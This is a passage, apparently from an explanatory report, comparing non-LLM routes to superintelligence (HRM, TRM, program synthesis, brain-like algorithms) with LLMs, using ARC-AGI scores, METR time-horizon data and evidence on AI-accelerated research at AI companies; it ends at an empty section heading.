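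A simple principle doesn't guarantee quick progress either. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, but researchers still needed years to get from that core to today's systems. He also expects developers to combine early brain-like systems with LLMs or train them on human examples. Developers could use 10²⁶ FLOP to train these systems to imitate the best human work, which is far more imitation than a person could ever do. The systems would then be useful at an earlier and weaker stage, and progress would be more gradual and easier to see.

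Game-playing programs give some idea of the computing required. Greenblatt measures playing strength in standard deviations, a unit of how widely people's abilities vary. About 2% of players are more than two standard deviations above the median. He takes this as the level of a skilled human and defines strongly superhuman as 7.5 above the median, or about three beyond the best person. The gap is 5.5 standard deviations. If a program gains *s* of them with each tenfold increase in computing, it needs

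10^(5.5 ÷ *s*)

times as much computing to cross the gap. From AlphaGo Zero's training, Greenblatt estimates that *s* was between 2 and 4 and that crossing the gap would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much computing.

AlphaGo Zero passed through part of the human range in about a day. Between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, its Elo rating rose from 2,400, around the level of the thousandth-best human player, to 4,000, somewhat above the best. By hour 40 the run had used less than three times as much computing as by hour 15, although Greenblatt warns that measuring progress within one run can make it look too fast. The field took many years to get Go and chess programs through the human range. Those years include the time people needed to invent the algorithms, whereas the training run started with a finished one. Its speed is therefore only weak evidence for Byrnes's claim that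 little research would remain.

Progress may also be slower in broader work. Greenblatt (2025), in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, estimates that once AI matches top humans, each tenfold increase in effective compute (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips) would bring a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations. He bases this partly on how OpenAI's successive models did in exams and programming contests, and says the margin of error is huge. At that rate, crossing the same gap would take almost 40,000 times as much effective compute, although he estimates that each tenfold increase would also let more copies of the AI run, and at higher speed.

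Whether such increases would delay developers depends on the starting price. If the first human-level system cost $13,000 to train, a 300-fold increase would bring the cost to about $4 million, which a start-up could spend at once. Greenblatt suggests that the first version might instead need a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime. That would cost about $200 million at 2025 prices, and a 300-fold increase would bring it to $60 billion. Developers would then have to wait for cheaper chips or find better algorithms, and those delays are the bottleneck that Byrnes says he can't see.

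### Byrnes's answers

Byrnes doubts that imitation would help a brain-like system. He thinks that if a student had a reflex to repeat whatever her teacher said in the same situation, it would get in the way of understanding. Learning to predict the teacher is useful, but he regards that as a different process. Greenblatt replied that it doesn't matter much whether the learning is called imitation, because people learn a good deal from human examples and a machine could learn from many more.

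Another reader suggested that the brain might depend on about 20 innovations. Evolution works in small steps, so each innovation must have been useful when it appeared, and engineers might build useful but limited systems with only some of them. A different reader replied that people who copy a finished machine may add its parts in a different order than its inventors did. Engineers developed the modern steam engine through simpler engines that worked, but a copy of it might not run until the last part was in place.

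Byrnes's main answer is that he counts his 0 to 30 person-years only from the point when the new system does something impressive that LLMs can't do. He doesn't count the work that went into weaker versions that perform no better than an LLM.

This makes the fourth premise easier to satisfy, but also less informative. As LLMs improve, a new system has to be more capable before it impresses anyone, so it has less left to improve before it reaches superintelligence, even if research goes no faster. If LLMs came close to superintelligence, almost any system that surpassed them would seem to arrive suddenly. The public might still get very little warning, as Byrnes fears, but the system's developers could have spent decades improving it.

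Byrnes also compares LLMs to the Go programs that preceded AlphaGo, which were competent but couldn't beat the best players. Greenblatt points out that this comparison suggests a different future from the one Byrnes predicts. LLMs would first automate a large share of human work, and the new paradigm would then need a year or two and vast computing resources to surpass the best humans. Byrnes accepts that the analogy is imperfect.

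### Evidence from the history of LLMs

In February 2026 Byrnes looked at how LLMs have improved for evidence about takeoff speed. Takeoff will probably be slow if a new kind of AI needs thousands of person-years of small refinements before it works efficiently, but it could be fast if researchers soon get close to the best that a method can do.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes says he thinks changes to the core learning algorithm have improved training efficiency by less than ten times since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and a 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against data. Published estimates seem to support a long series of refinements instead. The research group Epoch AI found that the computing required for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which would multiply efficiency by about 1,400 over seven years.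 Byrnes argues that this figure is misleading, and much of his evidence comes from *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT (2025). Most of the innovations they tested gave small gains, less than tenfold in total. The largest gains came from a few changes whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, so a single invention can look like years of steady progress as runs get larger.

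Byrnes tests his account on nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, roughly 600 times less than the approximately $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, more efficient use of the hardware for 2.5 and better data for 8, which multiply to 600. He chose these guesses to show that his account can fit the total, so they don't confirm it.

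He calls the history weak evidence in either direction and says he has no experience training LLMs. But he expects a brain-like system to improve even faster than LLMs did, because it wouldn't depend on collecting better data and because researchers could test new ideas in cheap training runs. The second reason assumes training is already cheap. Gundlach and colleagues' results also suggest a problem for his view. If the next important algorithm, like the transformer, has its largest advantage in very large runs, small groups could miss its value and large companies might see it first.

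### How much less data people need

People seem to learn from much less data than LLMs do. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while the largest K2 model processed 15 trillion tokens in its main pretraining stage, about 150,000 times as many. A good StarCraft II player may need less than a year of practice, but AlphaStar practised for the equivalent of about 13,000 years after studying human games. Many people conclude that the brain has a far better learning algorithm.

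In 2026 critics of that conclusion argued that most such comparisons are unfair, because people start a new task with a lot of relevant knowledge. Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) found that people usually finished a simple video game in less than two minutes. When the researchers redrew the game so that players could no longer recognise ladders, keys and other objects, players took more than 20 minutes. The change had little effect on a learning program that had never used those visual clues.

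LeCun's argument about vision applies here too. By the age of 12, a child's eyes have sent the brain about 300 terabytes of data, roughly ten times the size of 15 trillion tokens of text. But the example of people born blind counts against this comparison as well. Byrnes estimates that vision supplies more than 99% of sensory data, so a blind child would receive less than 3 terabytes, at most a tenth of what the LLM gets.

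The brain's size may explain part of the difference. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) found that an LLM's prediction error follows

error = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. A larger network can therefore reach the same error with less data. But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has pointed out that this can't close the whole gap. When developers choose the most economical mix, the second and third terms are about equal. An infinitely large network would remove the second term, so the third could roughly double without raising the total error. With *β* at about 0.28, that would reduce the data required by a factor of only about ten.

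Some algorithms already learn from little experience. EfficientZero V2, which plans with a learned model of each game, beat the standard human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. It did badly when a game required long exploration, scoring 100 on *Private Eye* compared with about 70,000 for a person. Such systems need less data but more computing, because they simulate many possible futures and reuse old experience. The critics therefore expect that closing the gap with humans will take even more computing. They estimate that training an AGI would take at least a thousand times as much computing as the best consumer chip can provide.

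Byrnes replies that his cost estimate comes mainly from the brain's computation, not from how little data people need. He also proposes what he considers a fairer driving comparison, in which any known general learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then 30 hours of driving lessons. He says no such algorithm would learn to drive like a person, and that car companies would have used one that could. One critic gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could match human drivers after about two years of varied driving, but thinks it would need more than a thousand times the memory of the computers in today's Teslas. Nobody has tried either experiment at full scale.

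### When the algorithm might arrive

Byrnes offers his range of 5 to 25 years as a rough guess. To support the short end, he points out that developers took only five years to get from the first LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, even though they had to build large data centres and train many new experts. A cheap new paradigm might need neither. To support the long end, he says he sees no reason to be confident that researchers will solve an open problem by 2050.

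One sceptical reader sees little reason to expect success in the next decade if LLMs stall, because neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its central algorithm. The commenter who put the cost of a human lifetime's computing at about $200,000 replied that experiments on that scale have only recently become affordable, and expects the cost to fall to around $30,000 by 2030. But the same commenter thinks cheaper computing and growing investment in AI research alone justify at most about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years. Cheaper computing lets researchers test more ideas but doesn't help them choose which ones to test. Byrnes himself doubts that anyone will succeed before 2030, judging by the research he has seen.

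## Small recursive networks and program search: a forecast that can be checked

Byrnes expects a brain-like system to need very little computing power. In 2025, two neural networks with fewer than 30 million weights outscored several well-known LLMs on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning. One observer concluded that a small successor would probably match GPT-4 within six months. He or she gave a probability, criteria and a deadline in February 2026, so the forecast can be checked.

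### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. Each puzzle therefore has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from two or three examples. In this simplified puzzle, digits stand for colours and 0 for an empty square:

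```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
in       out       in       out       in       out
0 3 0    0 0 0     5 0 0    0 0 0     0 7 4    ?
0 0 0    0 0 0     0 0 0    5 0 0     0 6 0
0 0 0    0 3 0     2 0 0    2 0 0     0 0 0
```

The rule is that coloured squares fall until they reach the bottom or land on another square. In the test, the 7 and the 6 drop one row and the 4 drops two, so the rows of the answer are 0 0 0, 0 7 0 and 0 6 4. The first example also fits the rule "move everything down two rows", but that rule would push the 2 off the grid in the second example. Real puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 squares. The solver gets two attempts, and every square has to be right.

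These puzzles seemed to favour systems other than LLMs. Memorised text helps little with an unfamiliar rule, and ARC-AGI's organisers keep the puzzles used for official scores off the internet. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) also points out that a single wrong token can make an LLM's answer wrong.

In June 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, a million-dollar contest to test whether AGI needs new ideas. The best score on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, rose from 33% to 55.5% during that year's contest (ARC Prize, 2024). A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

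### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2025) describes HRM, a small network from Sapient Intelligence, a start-up in Singapore. HRM has 27 million weights, about 1/25,000 as many as the LLM DeepSeek R1. Training starts from random weights and uses no text. For ARC-AGI, the researchers trained it on about 1,000 puzzles, which they multiplied by rotating, flipping, shifting and recolouring the grids.

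HRM has a fast module and a slow module, a design loosely inspired by the brain. Each keeps a list of numbers that represents its current state. The fast module updates its list twice, using the puzzle and the slow module's list, and the slow module then updates its own list once. The network goes through this cycle twice and produces an answer. It can then make further passes, up to 16 in total, each starting from the state where the last one ended. Each module has four layers, so a full run computes 4 × 3 × 2 × 16 = 384 layers, although the network stores only eight.

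After each pass in training, an algorithm compares the network's answer with the correct one and adjusts the weights. The network therefore learns to improve an unfinished answer. It also learns to estimate whether another pass is worthwhile.

HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Claude 3.7. It scored 5% on ARC-AGI-2. It also solved 55% of a set of extremely difficult Sudoku puzzles, after training on 1,000 of them, while the LLMs in the comparison solved none. But those LLMs had to answer in text. An LLM that could write and run a short program would probably have solved every puzzle.

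The comparison also left out the strongest LLM result. In December 2024 ARC Prize had reported 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 for an early version of OpenAI's o3, although at a much higher cost. HRM's achievement was doing fairly well with a tiny network and no pretraining.

### Which component produced the gains

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on those from ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize called the first score impressive for such a small model but didn't consider the second meaningful progress. The ARC-AGI-1 score was about nine points lower than HRM's score on the public puzzles. That drop was on the high side of normal, but a network that had merely overfitted to the public puzzles would have done far worse on the hidden ones.

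The testers then changed one component at a time. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about 5 points, even though they hadn't tuned the transformer, so the brain-inspired hierarchy contributed little. Repeated refinement mattered much more. A second pass raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled the single-pass score. Most of the benefit came from refinement during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both were limited to one pass in the test.

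In another experiment, the testers trained HRM on only the 400 puzzles in the public evaluation, leaving out the other 560 it normally trained on. HRM saw the examples from those 400 puzzles but not the test answers. Its score fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of its performance came from training on examples from the same puzzles it was tested on.

HRM solves puzzles less like a human than you might expect from its scores. When it answers, it receives the test input and a code identifying the puzzle, but not the puzzle's examples. It learned during training which transformation goes with each code. For the puzzle above, it would have learned from many variants of the two examples that the code means "squares fall". A new puzzle has no code, so HRM can't attempt it without more training.

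### The Tiny Recursive Model

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung in Montreal, kept the refinement and removed most of the rest. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), published in October 2025, has 7 million weights in a single network of two layers. It works with the puzzle *x*, a draft answer *y* and some working notes *z*, all in the form of numbers:

1. It updates the notes six times, using *z* ← *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*).
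2. It updates the answer once, using *y* ← *f*(*y*, *z*).
3. It carries out these two steps three times, which completes one round of improvement.
4. It repeats the round up to 16 times, starting each time from the latest answer and notes.

The same small network *f* does all of this, so it can run up to 7 × 3 × 16 = 336 times on one puzzle. TRM trained for about three days on four H100 chips. It scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Both scores are higher than HRM's, although TRM has only about a quarter as many weights. On the difficult Sudoku puzzles, one version of TRM reached 87.4%.

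These results don't show that a larger TRM would perform better. When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled the number of layers and reduced the repetitions to match, accuracy on Sudoku fell from 87.4% to 79.5%. She suspects that the larger network memorised its small training set, but says she has no theory for why repetition helps so much. The version that did best on Sudoku solved none of the mazes in another test, while a different version solved 85%. LLM developers can plan around fairly predictable gains from scale, but nobody has yet shown a similar trend for TRM.

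Later tests found that TRM depends on puzzle codes, as HRM does. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM's score fell to zero when the researchers replaced a puzzle's code with a blank or random one. Taking a vote over the network's answers to 1,000 variants of each puzzle added 10.75 points, and the network reached most of its final accuracy by the first refinement step. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) examined HRM and found that it tends to stop at the first stable answer, even if that answer is wrong. The same study improved HRM's performance considerably by correcting this and other flaws, so the method can probably be improved further, at least on puzzles.

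### The prediction of July 2025

In late July 2025, a few weeks after the HRM paper, *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that AI safety researchers were paying too much attention to LLMs. It grouped HRM with other methods that try to learn more from each piece of data, including some that update a network's weights during use. It predicted that this research would soon produce a small model at GPT-4's level that learns constantly and so has effectively no limit on what it can take into account.

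The post gave about a 75% chance that a model meeting four conditions would appear before 1 February 2026:

- It would not adapt a pretrained transformer or learn from a larger pretrained model's outputs.
- It would come out of the research the post described.
- Its language abilities would equal or surpass GPT-4's.
- It would have at least ten times fewer weights than GPT-4, and perhaps a hundred times fewer.

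Continual learning, although central to the post's argument, was only a bonus in this list.

The argument relied mainly on efficiency. If HRM could beat an LLM thousands of times its size on ARC-AGI, even a method that lost most of its advantage when scaled up might change the field. The author also saw the brain as proof that very efficient learning is possible.

One reader objected that 27 million weights take up about 54 megabytes, far too little for broad knowledge of the world. Another argued that HRM's size didn't show unusual efficiency, because AlphaZero has a similar number of weights and is also superb at one narrow task. A third suggested that if the method had an obvious application to language, its inventors would already have tried it. The author agreed that HRM would have to grow, but thought it could match leading models at a tenth or a hundredth of their size.

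A prediction market on a similar question put the probability at 12%, and later at 9%. The author also became less confident in the specific prediction after ARC Prize published its tests and OpenAI released GPT-5, but still thought this kind of research could produce a surprise.

### What happened by the deadline and afterwards

No model that met the four conditions appears to have come out by 1 February 2026. Sapient, which the post had named as the kind of lab likely to succeed, launched its language model HRM-Text on 18 May, three and a half months late. The delay had a technical cause. The loops that help HRM refine an answer made it unstable when it trained on language, according to The Indian Express' *What is HRM-Text, a new frontier-level AI model built from scratch*. Sapient's researchers had to add a way to keep its internal signals steady, and began training with short loops before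 lengthening them.

Sapient Intelligence (2026) says HRM-Text, which has a billion weights, can be trained in a day for about $1,000, on 40 billion tokens. The company reports a score of 60.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing would get 25%. That is well below the 86.4% GPT-4 scored in 2023. On MATH, a set of competition problems, HRM-Text scored 56.2%, above the 42.5% that Microsoft researchers measured for the original GPT-4.

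Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text-1B*, the technical description published with the model, shows more clearly what is still missing. HRM-Text handles at most 4,096 tokens at once and was not trained on code or as a conversational assistant. Nothing in the description suggests that it keeps learning during use. Some of its training data is synthetic, and if a larger LLM wrote that data, the model would arguably fail the first condition as well.

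HRM-Text is a small and unusual LLM if systems are classified by where they get their knowledge. Sapient describes its training as task completion, but the model still learns to produce written responses to written instructions. Its loops change how it computes an answer, but not where its knowledge comes from. HRM had to start learning from text to gain the general abilities that the post predicted.

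The prediction therefore failed, and HRM-Text would not have satisfied it even with a later deadline. The chance of failure was 25% in the post and eventually 91% in the market, so the outcome favours the market's estimate by about 3.6 to 1. This is decent evidence that the author overestimated how quickly success on puzzles would carry over to language. It is very weak evidence about the longer term, because someone who expected the same research to succeed in 2035 would also have expected no success by February 2026.

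*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (September 2026) describes a growing family of these networks, but still lists Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI as HRM's strengths. It also notes that when a model reasons in numbers instead of words, people lose a written trace they could check.

### Searching for a program

Program synthesis is a more direct way to find a rule from examples. The system searches for a short computer program that turns every example input into the right output, then runs that program on the test input. For the falling squares, the program might be "in each column, move the coloured squares to the bottom and keep their order". A computer can check this program against both examples almost instantly, and if the program is right, it will also work on a 30 by 30 grid.

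Program search is difficult because there are so many possible programs. With 50 building blocks, such as "rotate", "recolour" and "select the largest shape", there are 50¹⁰ (about 10¹⁷) ten-step programs. A system can't try them all, so it needs some way to guess which are worth testing.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, trains a network of only 76,000 weights on a single puzzle. It looks for the shortest description from which the network can reproduce the grids, rather than searching through separate programs. A description that captures the rule is shorter than a list of every square, so compression pushes the network towards the rule. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles with no pretraining, taking about 20 minutes for each on a gaming chip (ARC Prize, 2025). ARC Prize thinks HRM does something similar when it trains, because its weights come to contain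 a hidden program for each puzzle.

Other systems use an LLM to generate candidate solutions, so they count as LLM systems, as does DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Jeremy Berman's system evolves instructions in plain English, and Eric Pang's evolves Python programs and builds a library of useful parts. Both test many candidates on the examples and use the results to improve the next batch. ARC Prize calls this a refinement loop and considers it the main theme of AI progress in 2025.

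Chollet and Knoop founded Ndea in 2025 to build AGI around program synthesis. They want a neural network to guide the search for programs, much as AlphaZero's network suggests which moves to examine. If the network could narrow 50 building blocks to the best five at each step, a ten-step search would cover about 10 million programs, which a computer can test. A program found this way would be exact, and people could read it. Whether Ndea's approach counts as a non-LLM route depends on whether the guiding network gets its competence from human text.

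One objection is that ARC-AGI suits this method unusually well. The examples contain no errors, the right program is short, and a computer can check it. A doctor's diagnosis or a company's strategy has none of these advantages, and nobody knows which building blocks a program for either would need. Systems such as Pang's, which add to their own library as they work, offer a partial answer. But the evidence for this comes from puzzles, and much of the systems' initial knowledge comes from the LLM.

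### Neurosymbolic AI and Gary Marcus

Program synthesis guided by a neural network is one form of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In the 1970s, programmers built medical systems entirely from rules they got by interviewing doctors. People could understand these rules, but the systems failed when a case didn't fit them, and they left out whatever the doctors couldn't put into words. A hybrid is supposed to have both the flexibility of neural networks and the reliability of rules.

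The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for such hybrids for more than two decades. In a 1998 experiment, he trained a simple network to repeat binary numbers, but used only even ones, which end in 0. The network never learned to copy a final 1, so it got odd numbers wrong. A person would infer that the output equals the input and apply that rule to any number. Marcus thinks LLMs have a larger version of this problem and remain unreliable when a task differs enough from their training data. He would keep neural networks, but thinks general intelligence also needs explicit operations on variables and a structured model of the world.

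LLMs have improved a great deal since Marcus first made this criticism. He replies that part of the improvement comes from letting them write and run code, which is a symbolic tool, and that this supports his case. He has a point, since an LLM that solves Sudoku by writing a solver is a hybrid in his sense. But his view is then compatible with LLMs reaching superintelligence first, as long as they use such tools. He is arguing against relying on a neural network alone, which most LLM developers no longer do.

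Start-ups are also building hybrids on top of LLMs. Unreasonable Labs, co-founded by the former DeepMind scientist Yuan Cao, raised $13.5 million in March 2026 to build a system that generates scientific hypotheses. Cao thinks an LLM can recombine what it has stored but can't invent truly new concepts without a symbolic procedure. The company says that in an early demonstration its system designed a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. The magazine Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, and its writer and editor, who said they had no expertise in the field, thought the resulting designs looked similar. Scientists had published work on such structures for decades, so the demonstration doesn't show that the hybrid went beyond existing knowledge.

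### Language models on the same puzzles

LLMs have since overtaken the small systems on the puzzles that seemed to suit LLMs least. The scores below come from different sets of public and hidden puzzles, so small differences mean little. A dash means no figure is given here.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, tested by ARC Prize (2025) | 32% | 2% | $1.48 and $1.68 |
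| TRM (2025) | 44.6% | 7.8% | – |
| CompressARC (2025) | 20% | 4% | – |
| NVARC, winner of the 2025 contest | – | 24% | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | – | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with a refinement loop (2025) | – | 54% | about $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 98% | – | $0.52 |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 97.5% | – | – |

ARC Prize verified the scores of both 2026 models, according to its July 2026 post "Claude Opus 5". Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about three times as many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles as HRM did in ARC Prize's test, at about a third of the cost per puzzle.

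The costs cover different things. HRM's includes training the network, which must be repeated for new puzzles. Gemini's excludes its far more expensive pretraining, but Google can spread that expense over the model's other uses. The cheapest entry, NVARC, combined a small LLM with components based on TRM, so a system that relies partly on pretraining already uses ideas from the small networks.

The small networks and the LLMs differ more in generality than in score. IBM's *What Is a Hierarchical Reasoning Model?* calls the comparison "apples-to-oranges" because HRM has to train on the kind of problem it will solve and can't hold a conversation or write code. The LLMs at the bottom of the table can do both and also solve the puzzles.

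ARC Prize doubts that the LLMs' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 reflect reasoning alone. In its tests, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used ARC's colour code, in which 3 means green, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the puzzles. This suggests that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training, which may have helped it with hidden puzzles of the same type. ARC Prize still regarded the progress as real, but argued in December 2025 that AGI would need new ideas, such as a way to separate reasoning from knowledge.

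Its next test, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the grids with unfamiliar games whose goals the player has to discover. When it came out in March 2026, the best LLM scored about 0.5%. ARC Prize's "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" reports that in September the model scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard conditions and 99.9% with memory features OpenAI had designed. The organisers had expected this format to require new ideas, so either it didn't or an LLM developer found them within six months.

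## Whether language models arrive first or invent their successor

The main reason to expect LLMs to reach superintelligence first is that they can do a far wider range of work than the five alternatives and now do part of the research that improves them. But it may not be clear which approach got there first. Developers could build one of the alternative methods into an LLM, an LLM could invent the system that surpasses it, or LLMs could reach AGI but need something else to go further.

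### The length of tasks that models complete

The best-known measure of LLM progress comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. Each AI model then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

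chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining number, *h*, is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 33% chance on a four-hour one.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in March 2026. In recent years the horizon has doubled about every four months. At that rate, it would pass 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in the summer of 2028. An LLM that could complete a year of AI research by itself would leave little time for other approaches to reach superintelligence first.

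METR warns against reading too much into its measure, and calls results above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using. A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour task. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, and never solved another third. The people METR timed were also new to each project, so an experienced employee would have been faster. A computer can score nearly all the tasks automatically, but the models did substantially worse when METR had their work judged as a whole.

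Fithian (2026) analyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes, but rises steadily after that. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress less impressive, but not the more recent progress on longer tasks.

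METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also says that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. In one new task, models designed tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing a promising research direction takes the same kind of judgement as these tasks.

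### AI research inside the companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, reports how often the company's agents completed real research tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also depended heavily on the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 35% for launching them.

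Fitting the type of curve METR uses to these four figures gives a rough 50% horizon of 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The October figure is far below the 16 hours METR measured on its own tasks and close to the 2 hours and 17 minutes it first reported for GPT-5 in August 2025. By this estimate, performance is more than a year behind the benchmark, but the horizon on real work doubled about every five months, nearly as fast as METR's.

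Reliability seems to be improving more slowly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He concludes that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rely too heavily on tidy benchmarks. Reliability matters for AI research because an agent that fails half the time needs someone to catch its failures.

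Anthropic's figures are more dramatic. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites Anthropic's claim that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the company introduced its coding agent. In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, although it used its own models to judge this. Neither figure shows how much Claude speeds up research, because code is only part of the work and some parts matter much more than others.

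METR tried to measure the speed-up directly by studying Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewing about 15 employees. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's researchers thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. They attributed most of the current acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Staff told them AI mostly helped people with research rather than doing it alone.

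Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress would take far more than twice the research labour. If half of past progress came from more computing power and half from better algorithms, and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates about ten times, because easy discoveries run out faster as research speeds up.

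Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which fits her estimate, but such reports can be badly wrong. In an early 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, but people may still misjudge how much the tools help.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that publishing it could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much. The public estimate also depends on how METR analyses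 the benchmarks. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

In September, Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling in the pace of its research. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5. By November it was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling due to AI. AI therefore seems likely to be speeding up Anthropic's research a good deal, but a doubling is not yet well established.

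### Whether the acceleration feeds on itself

If better AI speeds up AI research, research could keep getting faster without further growth in computing power. This depends on how much each doubling of AI capability speeds up research and how much more work the next doubling takes. Suppose each doubling makes research twice as fast, but the next one takes 1.5 times as much work. If the first doubling took 12 months, the second would take 9 and the third less than 7. If each doubling instead took 2.5 times as much work as the one before, the second would take 15 months and progress would slow down.

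Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR and seven other economists study such loops in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In a METR note (2026) on the paper, Cunningham and Whitfill write that the most uncertain link is how much a better model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They say shortages of data, computing power or experiments could cause an acceleration to die out. They don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also call their numerical estimates very loose.

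METR's later study of Anthropic found no clear bottleneck in the next 12 months. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. He thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research later.

All this makes LLMs the most likely to arrive first, if they can reach superintelligence. The evidence is weaker on whether they can, because most of it concerns tasks with clear answers, and Byrnes expects LLMs to keep improving at those. Governments or companies could also change the order of arrival. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow down. Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 1* that campaigns and rules aimed at LLMs and giant data centres would barely affect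 researchers who test new ideas on small models. A slowdown aimed at LLMs would therefore delay them and give the other routes more time.

### When developers absorb a rival's method

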